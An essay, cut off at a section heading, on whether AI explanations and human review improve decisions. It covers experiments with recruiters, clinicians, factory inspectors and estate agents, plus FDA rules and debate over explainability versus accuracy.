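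Suppose a recruiter reviews 100 recommendations about job applicants, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations she overrides (of 20) | 6 | 8 |
| Right recommendations she overrides (of 80) | 4 | 12 |
| Errors that remain | 14 + 4 = 18 | 12 + 12 = 24 |

With explanations, the reviewer catches more of the software's mistakes but reverses three times as many correct recommendations. The company ends up with 24 errors, compared with 20 if it had always followed the software.

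### Overriding more and telling right from wrong

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates two things that affect the recruiter's results. One is her threshold, meaning how suspicious she has to be before she overrides. The other is her sensitivity, meaning how well she can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. The usual measure of sensitivity is:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

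Here *H* is the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer overrides and *F* is the share of right ones. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes about −1.64. If she overrides right and wrong recommendations equally often, d′ is zero and her overrides are no better than chance.

Without explanations, the recruiter overrides 30% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones, so her d′, which measures how well she tells the two apart, is 1.12. With explanations, she overrides 40% of the wrong ones and 15% of the right ones, and her d′ falls to 0.78. If the explanations had only lowered her threshold for overriding, she would have caught eight wrong recommendations and reversed about seven right ones, for a total of 19 errors. She makes 24 errors, and the extra five come from the drop in d′.

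Counting errors this way treats them all as equally bad. With explanations, the recruiter catches two more wrong recommendations but also reverses eight more right ones. That is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than four times as much harm as a needless reversal. An employer might accept this tradeoff if the software's errors shut out good applicants and the recruiter's errors only led to a few unnecessary interviews.

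### Professionals who knew the advice was biased

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment on human oversight in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

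The applicants were 528 members of the public. They spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, as a proxy for job performance. They also received a sum of money, which was tripled, and decided how much to return to the lender, as a proxy for creditworthiness. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

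About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The advice came with a LIME explanation, which showed a grade for each characteristic. A professional using the generic model might see two plus signs beside "Male" and two minus signs beside "Female". The researchers also told this group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

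The professionals were no less likely to follow the biased generic model than the fair one, despite a clearer warning than most real recruiters will get. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair model, and those who used the generic model discriminated against women and Italians.

The professionals often went against the advice. Even when the overall grades were two steps apart, they chose the applicant with the higher grade only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But the generic model consistently favoured men, so even a weak influence was enough to reverse the direction of the gender discrimination. A low rate of agreement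 with a system is therefore poor evidence that its bias is harmless.

German professionals also tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians preferred Italians. These preferences affected choices about as much with either model as with no model. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of explanations, because everyone who received advice also received an explanation. It tests the combination that laws tend to require, a transparent system and a person who can overrule it. The payments also rewarded choosing productive applicants and carried no penalty for discrimination. In the researchers' tests, the generic models were right about 91% of the time and the fair ones about 85%, although the researchers did not check these figures on separate data. Some professionals may have noticed the bias and followed the advice anyway because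 they thought they would earn more.

A real employer can create the same incentive. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer's perspective, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A recruiter can learn from an explanation that a score depends on gender, but she may still need a rule requiring her to disregard it.

### Professors, teachers and gendered words

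An experiment at the University of Texas did include a group without explanations. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 members of the public to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Recruiters searching for candidates online face a similar task when a profile doesn't state the person's occupation.

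Everyone saw the same recommendations for 14 biographies. Eight were right, and the six wrong ones followed stereotypes, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. One group saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten". A third also saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband" or, less obviously, "dance" and "engineering". The highlights came from two real models that agreed on all 14 biographies, so only the explanations differed.

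Participants were right 59.5% of the time without explanations, 56.9% with explanations that used job-related words, and 58.0% with explanations that used gendered words. The differences were not statistically significant. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 57.1%, so the reviewers added very little in any group.

The explanations affected which recommendations people overrode. According to Gallaga's university summary, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, participants who saw gendered words overrode the advice 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related words. But they reversed more correct recommendations as well as more incorrect ones. When the model classified a woman as a teacher, they were more likely to classify her as a professor, whether or not she was one.

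This made the results fairer by one measure. Without explanations, participants wrongly labelled 41.3% of women professors as teachers, compared with 21.9% of men professors. When the explanations highlighted gendered words, the gap shrank from about 19 percentage points to 9.7, because participants made this mistake less often about women and more often about men. An employer that measured only the gap would think its reviewers had become better at finding errors.

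Job-related words had the opposite effect, widening the gap between men and women. Participants who saw them also rated the system fairer (3.53 out of 5, compared with 2.54 for gendered words), although the two systems gave identical advice. Participants who gave the lowest ratings overrode 52% of recommendations, while those who gave the highest overrode 31%. The balance between good and bad overrides was about the same throughout. Participants rated the system after finishing the task, so the link doesn't prove that a low opinion of it caused the overrides.

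A provider could take advantage of this. If its model reproduces a gender bias through words that seem acceptable, its customers' recruiters will probably see less reason to object than if the model used the word "husband".

The participants were not recruiters and earned only five pence for each right answer. Schoeffer and colleagues also chose difficult biographies and made sure that 43% of the recommendations were wrong, a higher error rate than most employers would tolerate. These choices should have given explanations many chances to help, but the study may understate how much reviewers could add when errors are easier to spot.

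### Written reasons and the screening of new ideas

Language models can explain a recommendation in a paragraph that reads as if an experienced colleague wrote it. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested such explanations on people screening entries to an innovation challenge. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 proposals. According to the D^3 Institute at Harvard, 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 community screeners, and the researchers worked with MIT Solve, which runs such challenges.

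Some evaluators worked alone, some saw a recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. Adding the reasons made evaluators rely more on the advice but did not improve their decisions compared with the recommendation alone. There were also signs that the reasons led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

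*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the consultancy Okoone, describes a later version of the research, in which researchers compared each decision with the judgment of four experts. Evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time whether or not it gave reasons, while people who never saw its advice reached the same answer as the AI 54% of the time. The written reasons did make evaluators more willing to accept the AI's advice to reject a proposal. Evaluators who saw them passed fewer weak proposals but rejected substantially more that the experts wanted to keep.

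In both accounts, adding reasons to the recommendations did not improve evaluators' decisions. In the 2025 paper, evaluators made better decisions with recommendations than alone, whether or not reasons were given. But in Okoone's summary, only the bare recommendations helped, and adding reasons removed the improvement.

The researchers found that people made fewer "productive overrides", meaning correct rejections of bad advice, when the advice came with written reasons. The overall rate of agreement would not have revealed this problem, since it was about the same with and without reasons. An employer might also never notice it. A recruiter can spot a weak candidate within an hour of starting the interview, but she will probably never learn that a persuasive paragraph led her to reject a strong one.

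The benchmark is limited because four experts can be wrong about an early idea, particularly an unusual one, and nobody yet knew which proposals would succeed. CV screeners have firmer facts to check than people judging a new health project, so written reasons may do less harm when the errors are factual.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 participants questions with known answers. Each participant made 20 predictions, either about whether students had passed a course or about whether people earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, a language model that was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the prompt. Some participants also saw explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

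None of the explanation styles significantly changed how often participants were right. Participants followed the model significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but the extremely persuasive style had less effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. In an unplanned analysis, agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with right ones.

About 30% of participants who saw only the prediction did better than the model, as did 31% of those given neutral explanations. The shares were 22.5% and 23.8% for the two styles of persuasive explanation. These differences were not statistically significant, so they are at most weak evidence that persuasive explanations make it harder to improve on the model.

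GPT-4o is well behind current models. Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and did not expect a substantially different result. A more accurate model would leave reviewers fewer errors to catch, but might make them less inclined to look.

The neutral explanations made people override the AI less often, and the gendered words in the Texas experiment made them override it more often. In signal detection terms, the explanations mostly shifted people's threshold for overriding, and neither experiment found that they improved people's ability to tell the AI's correct outputs from its errors.

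### Why a reason can distract from an error

Written reasons can persuade people without giving them any new evidence. Lane and colleagues found that evaluators agreed more when the text was persuasive and reached consistent conclusions across the judging criteria. But consistency is weak evidence that an assessment is correct, because one misreading can affect every criterion. If a model mistakes a part-time job for a full-time one, it may criticise the applicant's productivity, ambition and progress separately, giving the recruiter three reasons for rejection based on the same mistake.

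Reviewers may also check whether the model's reasons are offensive instead of whether its answers are wrong. A participant in the Texas experiment who noticed the word "husband" had a good reason to distrust the model, but still had to read the rest of the biography to find out whether the woman taught at a school or a university.

This way of searching also misses indirect bias. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compares models that use a protected characteristic with models that use a stand-in for it (a proxy). Explanations helped people notice the direct bias but not the indirect bias, and tended to increase agreement with the biased model in both cases. Telling people about the model's bias, or about the link between the proxy and the protected characteristic, helped them recognise the indirect bias and make fairer decisions. A list that gives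 "career break" as a factor might therefore need a note that women take more career breaks.

Checking an explanation also takes effort. To test the claim that an applicant has "limited management experience", a recruiter has to read the job descriptions in the CV, which is much the same work as screening it herself. If she has about a minute, she probably can't read both the explanation and the CV carefully.

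In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about concentrating on borderline cases or using what they knew of the AI's weaknesses to find undeserved points. A recruiter could also look for errors where the tool is known to be weak if the provider's instructions listed those weaknesses, such as misreading CVs with two columns.

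### Warning people about the model's bias

One recent experiment is more encouraging about explanations. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), Daish, Dix and colleagues had 48 members of the public decide whether to grant parole. Each participant worked in three ways: alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a visual display of how biased the AI was between ethnic groups.

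The researchers built their cases from American court data. To keep the existing bias out of the cases, they assigned each criminal history to a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. If participants treated the groups differently, differences in criminal history could not be the reason.

With the bias display, participants showed significantly less bias by sex and ethnicity than when they decided alone. But they did only marginally better than with the same kind of recommendations and no display, so much of the improvement may have come from the recommendations, which the researchers had deliberately balanced, rather than from the explanations.

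The level of bias in each display was also randomly generated, so participants could not have used it to work out which recommendations were wrong. Any effect probably came from making them think about bias in general. That could still be useful, and the participants also performed better at the task. But someone who sees the warning on every file for a year may stop noticing it, even though it made people more careful during a short experiment.

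The professionals in Italy and Germany also received a warning about bias, but it did not reduce how much they followed the biased model. Their warning was a general statement alongside advice that could earn them money, whereas the parole participants saw a measure of bias as they made each decision. The tasks and participants differed too much to tell which of these differences mattered.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

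A simple way to protect a reviewer's judgment is to hide the recommendation until she has recorded her own. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this with 199 people on a nutrition task in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They also tried making people wait for the advice or ask for it. They called these methods cognitive forcing because each makes people think before they can agree.

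Together, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simply showing an explanation did, especially among people who enjoy demanding thinking. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so an employer that chose software based on recruiters' preferences would probably reject the most effective version.

The method also takes time. The two recruiters have about a minute for each of their 900 applications, so spending one more minute on each to write down a first opinion would add 15 hours of work and nearly double the review time. The employer could limit this step to borderline scores and a random sample of the rest, but then the recruiters would miss most errors among the confident rejections.

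Reviewers also need to respond usefully when they disagree with the software. If a recruiter would interview an applicant and the software would not, she might reread the CV, or she might just change her answer to match. Recording her first and final answers would at least let her employer see how often she changes her mind, and a later check could show whether those changes were right.

### Disclaimers, uncertainty and opposing reasons

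Marusich and colleagues describe a study in which Bo, Wan and Anderson compared several ways to help people rely on language models appropriately. A disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to improve reliance. Other methods reduced excessive reliance but slowed people's decisions.

Some of the same researchers had earlier found that people made better decisions when told how uncertain a prediction was than when given the prediction alone. Uncertainty estimates can show a reviewer which cases deserve her time, which a list of reasons usually doesn't do. They help only if they are accurate. A system that reports low uncertainty when it misjudges foreign diplomas would direct her attention away from the applicants who need it.

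According to Okoone, the researchers who ran the innovation experiment suggest showing reasons for and against each proposal, or explicitly inviting disagreement. For a job applicant, the system could present the best case for an interview beside the best case for rejection. This might reduce the advantage of a single fluent argument, but the experiment did not test it. The recruiter would have twice as much to read, and both arguments could repeat the same factual mistake.

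### Guidance, feedback and the reviewer's job

Professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre wanted guidance on when to override and feedback on whether decisions had turned out well, neither of which a new interface could provide alone. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recommend both, along with giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. They also want organisations to let reviewers record their reasons for an override, and to monitor the final decisions for bias instead of testing only the software.

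Monitoring overrides would address part of what the experiment found, since the professionals sometimes departed from fair advice to suit their own preferences. But if recruiters have to justify only their overrides, accepting the score becomes the easier choice. Asking for a short reason in a random sample of both overrides and acceptances would be fairer and produce better data.

Feedback is hard to provide in hiring because the employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. A provider could partly solve this by adding files with known errors to the queue, but feedback may not be enough. Marusich and colleagues told their participants after every answer whether it was right, and the explanations still did not make them more accurate. Twenty answers may be too few to learn from, and a recruiter who works with the same tool for months might do better.

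Reviewers might also get bored. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant that talked to 159 students in a university statistics course. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week for three months. The tutors found the work repetitive, felt cut off from the students and from each other, and could not see whether their comments had any effect.

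For the final weeks, the researchers added a filter and a sharing feature to the interface. The filter made the work more interesting by letting tutors choose which conversations to review, and the sharing feature gave them a sense of community that they valued. The study examined the tutors' experience rather than how many errors they caught, and with only eight people and no comparison group, it could not have measured a small improvement. If reviewers choose their own cases, they may avoid the dull ones where nobody expects a mistake.

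Even with the new interface, the tutors still doubted whether their work mattered. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their comments before students saw any changes, so the researchers used the comments to update the assistant only once. This precaution was sensible, but a tutor could flag the same kind of bad answer week after week and keep seeing it. A recruiter who repeatedly corrects the same misread diploma is in a similar position until someone fixes the tool.

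## Clinicians and factory inspectors: explanations for experts

Doctors and experienced inspectors usually have more to check a score against than recruiters, who often have little, because they know what a torn ligament or a missing component looks like. American law on medical software relies on that kind of knowledge. It exempts some software from medical device regulation if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves.

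### Reviewable software in American law

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains the four criteria in its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors, such as a heart trace.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, lab results or treatment guidelines.
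- It gives recommendations to health professionals rather than to patients.
- Its purpose is to let professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them when they diagnose or treat a patient.

Software that fails any of the four criteria remains a device, and its maker may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. The criteria are law, but the FDA's guidance on them does not bind developers. The current guidance dates from 29 January 2026. It replaced a version from 6 January, which had replaced one from 2022, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

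For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, list the information it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. These recommendations apply however complex or secret the software is. The FDA does not ask for an interpretable model or a feature attribution, so a black-box model could probably qualify if its developer described the method, the data and the test results well enough.

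Doctors can check some software recommendations more fully than others. In one of the FDA's examples, software flags a low potassium level when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug. The doctor can look at the lab result and see within seconds whether the warning is right. In another example, software predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The doctor can confirm all of those facts and still not know whether they mean a risk of 12% or 20%. The FDA's device rules would not normally apply to either program.

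A program that predicted heart problems in the next 24 hours would face the FDA's medical device rules. The FDA considers that clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias increases under such pressure. The AI Act's articles on oversight contain less about time. But the FDA's reasoning covers urgent decisions rather than heavy workloads, and a doctor with forty routine alerts to clear may have no more time for each than a colleague in an emergency.

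The fourth criterion also concerns what the developer intends. The FDA says developers may need to run usability tests, but they do not have to show that doctors catch wrong recommendations. The exemption therefore depends on the assumption that professionals who can see the basis of a recommendation will notice when it is wrong.

Several of the best tests of that assumption use medical images. The first criterion keeps software that analyzes such images under device regulation, so these tests are evidence about experts rather than about the exempt software. They also matter in Europe, where the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026).

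### Heatmaps on circuit boards and X-rays

The strongest evidence that explanations help experts comes from two randomised experiments. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues asked 48 workers at a Siemens factory to find faulty circuit boards, and 113 American radiologists to find lung lesions on chest X-rays. Everyone saw an AI score from 0 to 100 for each image. Some, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap highlighting the suspected defect or the area that mattered most to the score.

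The main measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of fault-free images a person classifies correctly and the share of faulty images they classify correctly. A person who approves every image therefore can't score well.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
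| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers gained 7.7 percentage points without taking longer, since both groups spent about five seconds on each board. Nearly three-quarters of those with heatmaps also did better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

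Most of this gain came from workers with heatmaps overruling fewer of the AI's correct predictions. The AI's accuracy figures imply that it judged 195 of the 200 boards correctly and misjudged five. Workers without heatmaps overruled about 13 of the correct predictions on average, compared with about three for workers with heatmaps. The two groups differed less in catching the AI's five errors, with workers without heatmaps catching 4.3 on average and those with heatmaps catching 4.8.

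The radiologists' 4.7-point gain came entirely from raising fewer false alarms, on about 10 of the 43 healthy X-rays instead of about 14. They found the same share of lesions with or without heatmaps. Those with heatmaps also overruled fewer of the AI's wrong predictions. The AI was wrong on only five X-rays, so this could be chance, but the heatmaps seem to have made the radiologists less willing to override it. Fewer false alarms spare patients needless scans, but these results don't support adding heatmaps to help radiologists catch more of the AI's errors.

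The radiologists were still useful. The AI alone found only 71.4% of the lesions, and the radiologists caught many of the rest, though they also raised more false alarms. That tradeoff is sensible when a missed lesion could be cancer.

In both experiments, faulty images made up 14% of the total, more than these experts normally see. The factory workers also had a picture of a faultless board beside each image, whether or not they saw heatmaps. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task online with people who had no factory experience, heatmaps improved their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as for the factory workers. This suggests that people relied more on the picture than on job experience to check the AI.

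### Knee scans and automation bias

A study of knee scans is less reassuring about experts. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, had 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals examine 200 MRI scans for a torn anterior cruciate ligament. Each clinician read every scan twice, at least two weeks apart, once with an AI diagnosis and once without. The researchers randomly decided who started with the AI.

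The clinicians saw the AI's diagnosis and how confident it was, but no heatmap or list of reasons. The researchers had told them how accurate the AI was, shown them examples of its mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely.

Clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with the AI. But of the 290 errors they made while using it, Wang and colleagues attributed 132, or 45.5%, to automation bias. In each of those cases, the clinician had answered correctly alone, then incorrectly after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis.

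That percentage makes the harm look larger than it was, because the AI had removed most of the other errors. Without the AI, the clinicians made roughly 1,000 errors in 8,000 readings. The AI corrected 833 mistakes and misled clinicians 132 times, a trade-off most patients would accept.

Some of the 132 cases may not be automation bias. In about 60 readings, clinicians went from a wrong answer to the right one even though the AI's diagnosis was wrong. The AI probably did not cause those improvements, so clinicians must sometimes change their minds between readings anyway. Still, when clinicians had read a scan correctly without the AI, they switched to a wrong answer about a quarter of the time if the AI was wrong, and less than 1% of the time if it was right.

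Specialists in sports medicine were more accurate than the others, but the AI misled them too. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that they had been misled. An inspector who asked these clinicians whether they checked the AI's output carefully would have received sincere but inaccurate answers.

When the AI was unsure, putting the probability of a tear between about 5% and 53%, clinicians did worse with its help than without it. Wang and colleagues therefore propose withholding the AI's diagnosis wherever it is more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. They estimate that this would have reduced automation bias by 41.7%. The estimate comes from the same readings they used to find the risky range, and it assumes that clinicians who saw no diagnosis would have answered as they did when reading without the AI.

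Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence*, explore a similar approach for AI that is less accurate for some groups of patients. Withholding doubtful predictions, unlike explaining them, spares the doctor from working out which ones are wrong. But somebody must be able to tell in advance where the AI is unreliable, and a model can give a wrong prediction with high confidence.

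### Explanations of a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations protect doctors from being misled by a systematically biased model. They showed clinicians nine descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to HealthDay (2023), a health news service, the clinicians assessed the first two cases without AI to establish their baseline accuracy. They then became more accurate with standard AI models and less accurate with deliberately biased ones.

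Jabbour said in MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* that regulators had suggested explanations to reduce such harm, but that nobody had established whether they worked. In the study of more than 450 clinicians, the explanations did not meaningfully protect them from the bias, Miliard reports in *JAMA research*.

These explanations were image-based, like the heatmaps in the factory. A highlighted area can show a doctor which part of the lung influenced the model, but a shadow there may fit both pneumonia and heart failure. If the model favours pneumonia too strongly, the highlighted area still looks reasonable, so the image does little to help the doctor notice the error.

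Senoner and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that mixed accurate and biased AI, in which explanations raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. They suggest that seeing biased AI made participants distrust the AI in general. This may well explain the smaller effect, but doctors in hospitals will also see good and bad predictions from the same system, so the smaller figure may be more realistic.

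### How explanations change experts' confidence

A reviewer who overrides a system assumes that her own judgment is more accurate, but experts are often poor judges of whether it is. In one of two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, 149 German estate agents estimated the listing prices of apartments. Those who received no AI explanations expected to come within 10% of the listing price 54.2% of the time, but did so only 10.8% of the time.

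The agents could price each apartment themselves or hand it to an AI, without seeing the AI's answer first. Before they chose, some saw graphs of how the AI generally weighed features such as living space and year of construction. Those agents expected to be right 43.7% of the time but were right only 14.4% of the time. They were overconfident by 29.3 percentage points, compared with 43.3 points for agents who did not see the graphs.

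The agents who saw the graphs knew their own limits better, so they delegated 54% of apartments to the AI instead of 41%, and the average error across all apartments was €183,929 instead of €335,426. The explanations therefore made the agents interfere less, but the AI would still have been more accurate on its own, with an average error of €113,524 if it had priced every apartment.

In a second experiment, 200 finance and insurance workers predicted whether borrowers had repaid their loans. Their overconfidence fell from 11.8 to 4.2 points, and their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66.0%. They lost more confidence about loans that most people misjudge than about easier ones, so they did not simply become more cautious in general.

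Participants did not learn to make better predictions themselves in either experiment. The effect appeared mainly when the AI's logic differed from their own. For example, an agent who has never thought much about the year of construction might see that the AI weights it heavily and start to doubt her own estimates for older buildings.

That helps if the AI is right about older buildings, but if it has picked up a misleading pattern, the same surprise could make a good agent give up a correct opinion. *Knowing (Not) to Know* acknowledges this risk, but its experiments did not use a biased model. Delegating in advance also differs from reviewing an answer the AI has already given.

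### The pooled evidence

Single experiments can be lucky or unusual, so an average across studies is useful. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies from 27 articles, in which people chose between set answers, some with explanations and some without. It reports effects in standard deviations, which measure how much individual results vary.

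| AI with explanations, compared with | Which studies | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | All | 0.52 |
| AI without explanations | All | 0.09 |
| AI without explanations | Low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| AI without explanations | Some concerns | 0.11 |
| AI without explanations | High risk of bias | 0.28 |

An effect of 0.52 means that a typical person with AI and explanations would outperform about 70% of people working alone. An effect of 0.09 means that this person would outperform about 54% of people given only the AI's prediction, where 50% would mean no difference. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the AI's predictions. A provider that tests a system with explanations only against unaided staff could therefore truthfully report a large improvement even if the explanations contributed almost nothing.

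Even 0.09 may be too high, because studies with a higher risk of bias, meaning weaknesses in their methods such as unclear randomisation or selective reporting, found larger effects. In the soundest studies, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Without the four weakest studies, the average falls to 0.07 and just misses statistical significance.

Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, examples of similar cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. Lawmakers would have little evidence for requiring any one of these types everywhere.

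The heatmap experiments stand out from this average. If their groups were about equal in size, the factory effect is roughly one standard deviation and the radiology effect about half of one. Haag found that a few unusual results accounted for most of the variation between studies, which suggests that explanations usually do little but occasionally help or harm a lot. Too few studies reported the AI's accuracy or the user's knowledge of AI for Haag to test whether either explains these differences.

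### When an explanation is cheap to check

Haag favors the cognitive fit account, in which information helps when its form suits the task. The factory and hospital cases suggest, more specifically, that an explanation can help an expert catch an error if checking the explanation takes less work than redoing the whole task, and if she already knows something that would show whether the AI is right.

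A heatmap on a circuit board meets both conditions. The worker compares the highlighted corner with a picture of a faultless board and sees whether a component is missing. On an X-ray, the highlighted spot might be a lesion or a blood vessel. The heatmap shows the radiologist where to look, but she still has to make the same difficult judgement as she would without it.

Some direct evidence supports this. In *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026), the philosopher Stefan Buijsman cites two studies in which researchers designed explanations to make the AI's answers easier to check. With these explanations, people followed fewer wrong answers and performed better overall. He also describes a study in which people solved puzzles with a chatbot that gave answers either with or without explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it after its accuracy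 dropped.

Even a good heatmap is better for checking false alarms than for finding missed defects. If the AI misses a cracked joint, the heatmap won't highlight it, and the worker has to search the whole board. The FDA similarly distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which she fails to act because nothing prompted her. The doctor who prescribes digoxin can easily check a warning about potassium, but only if the software displays one.

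This also suggests that developers could make the heart-risk program easier to review by showing the doctor that the blood pressure reading is eight months old, because she may remember that the patient has started new medication since then. A longer account of the program's statistical method would not help her decide whether 20% is right for that patient. The FDA's advice to flag missing and unexpected data is therefore probably more useful to her than its advice to describe how the developer built the algorithm.

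### Whether an accurate system needs explaining

Some philosophers think regulators should worry less about explanations and more about accuracy. Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has often used treatments without understanding why they work, so it would be odd to hold AI to a higher standard. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because doctors can understand it, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have needless tests.

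Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma take a similar view but require more than a good test score. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might test well, but it would still be unreliable in their sense, because experts know that faces are not a sound basis for that judgement. Maya Krishnan adds that organisations can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups, without explaining the model.

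In the knee study, clinicians made far fewer errors with an AI that gave only a diagnosis and a confidence level. It would be hard to justify withholding that AI until somebody could explain each diagnosis.

Buijsman argues that even if only outcomes matter, an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions. In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time with the AI and 55.5% without it, mainly because they usually kept their first answer when the AI disagreed. In another, 181 professional recruiters did worse with an AI that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort with the better one.

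Buijsman also argues that organisations need explanations to correct mistakes over time. Besides helping people contest decisions, explanations can help developers see why a model failed and make a more targeted repair. He admits that such repairs are still difficult, because developers often have few options beyond retraining the model.

These are good reasons to measure the decisions people make with a system, not just the system's accuracy. They are weaker as an argument for explanations, because most studies find that explanations do little to improve those decisions. Buijsman answers that current methods do not give people real understanding. For example, participants who see a feature attribution are often no better at predicting what the model will do next. That is a fair criticism, but it means the benefit of better explanations remains a prediction, except in a few studies where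 the explanations were designed to be easy to check.

He also concedes that if people make better decisions with an opaque system than with an explainable one, no one can object to the opaque system because of its outcomes. Other objections would remain, such as some philosophers' view that doctors must be able to explain a diagnosis to respect a patient's autonomy, even if the explanation doesn't change her treatment.

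Buijsman proposes using opaque systems for different tasks, so that people can explain the final decision without referring to the AI. One system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests which tests would reduce the uncertainty about a patient instead of predicting whether the patient has it. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from tests she understands. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, one radiologist and an AI examined each mammogram independently, and a woman went for further tests if either flagged a possible cancer. This method found more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists and saved a good deal of work.

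The Swedish radiologist could not defer to the AI, because its answer did not influence her own. But this arrangement depends on having a better test available, such as the biopsy a doctor can order when she doubts a mammogram. A loan officer who doubts a credit score has no equivalent test.

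## Whether explanations and human review raise trust, and whether it is deserved

Explanations and human review can change how much people trust a system without changing how often it is wrong. A loan officer who cannot test a credit score may judge it by the reasons on her screen. A refused applicant knows even less about the score, so she may judge the bank by whether it says a person checked the decision.

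One aim of the AI Act is to encourage people and organisations to use AI. *Human oversight of AI*, an essay in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes how human review is supposed to help by reducing risks, which gives people grounds for trust and leads more organisations to adopt AI. But people may trust a reviewed system even if the reviewers have not reduced its risks.

### What users say and what they do

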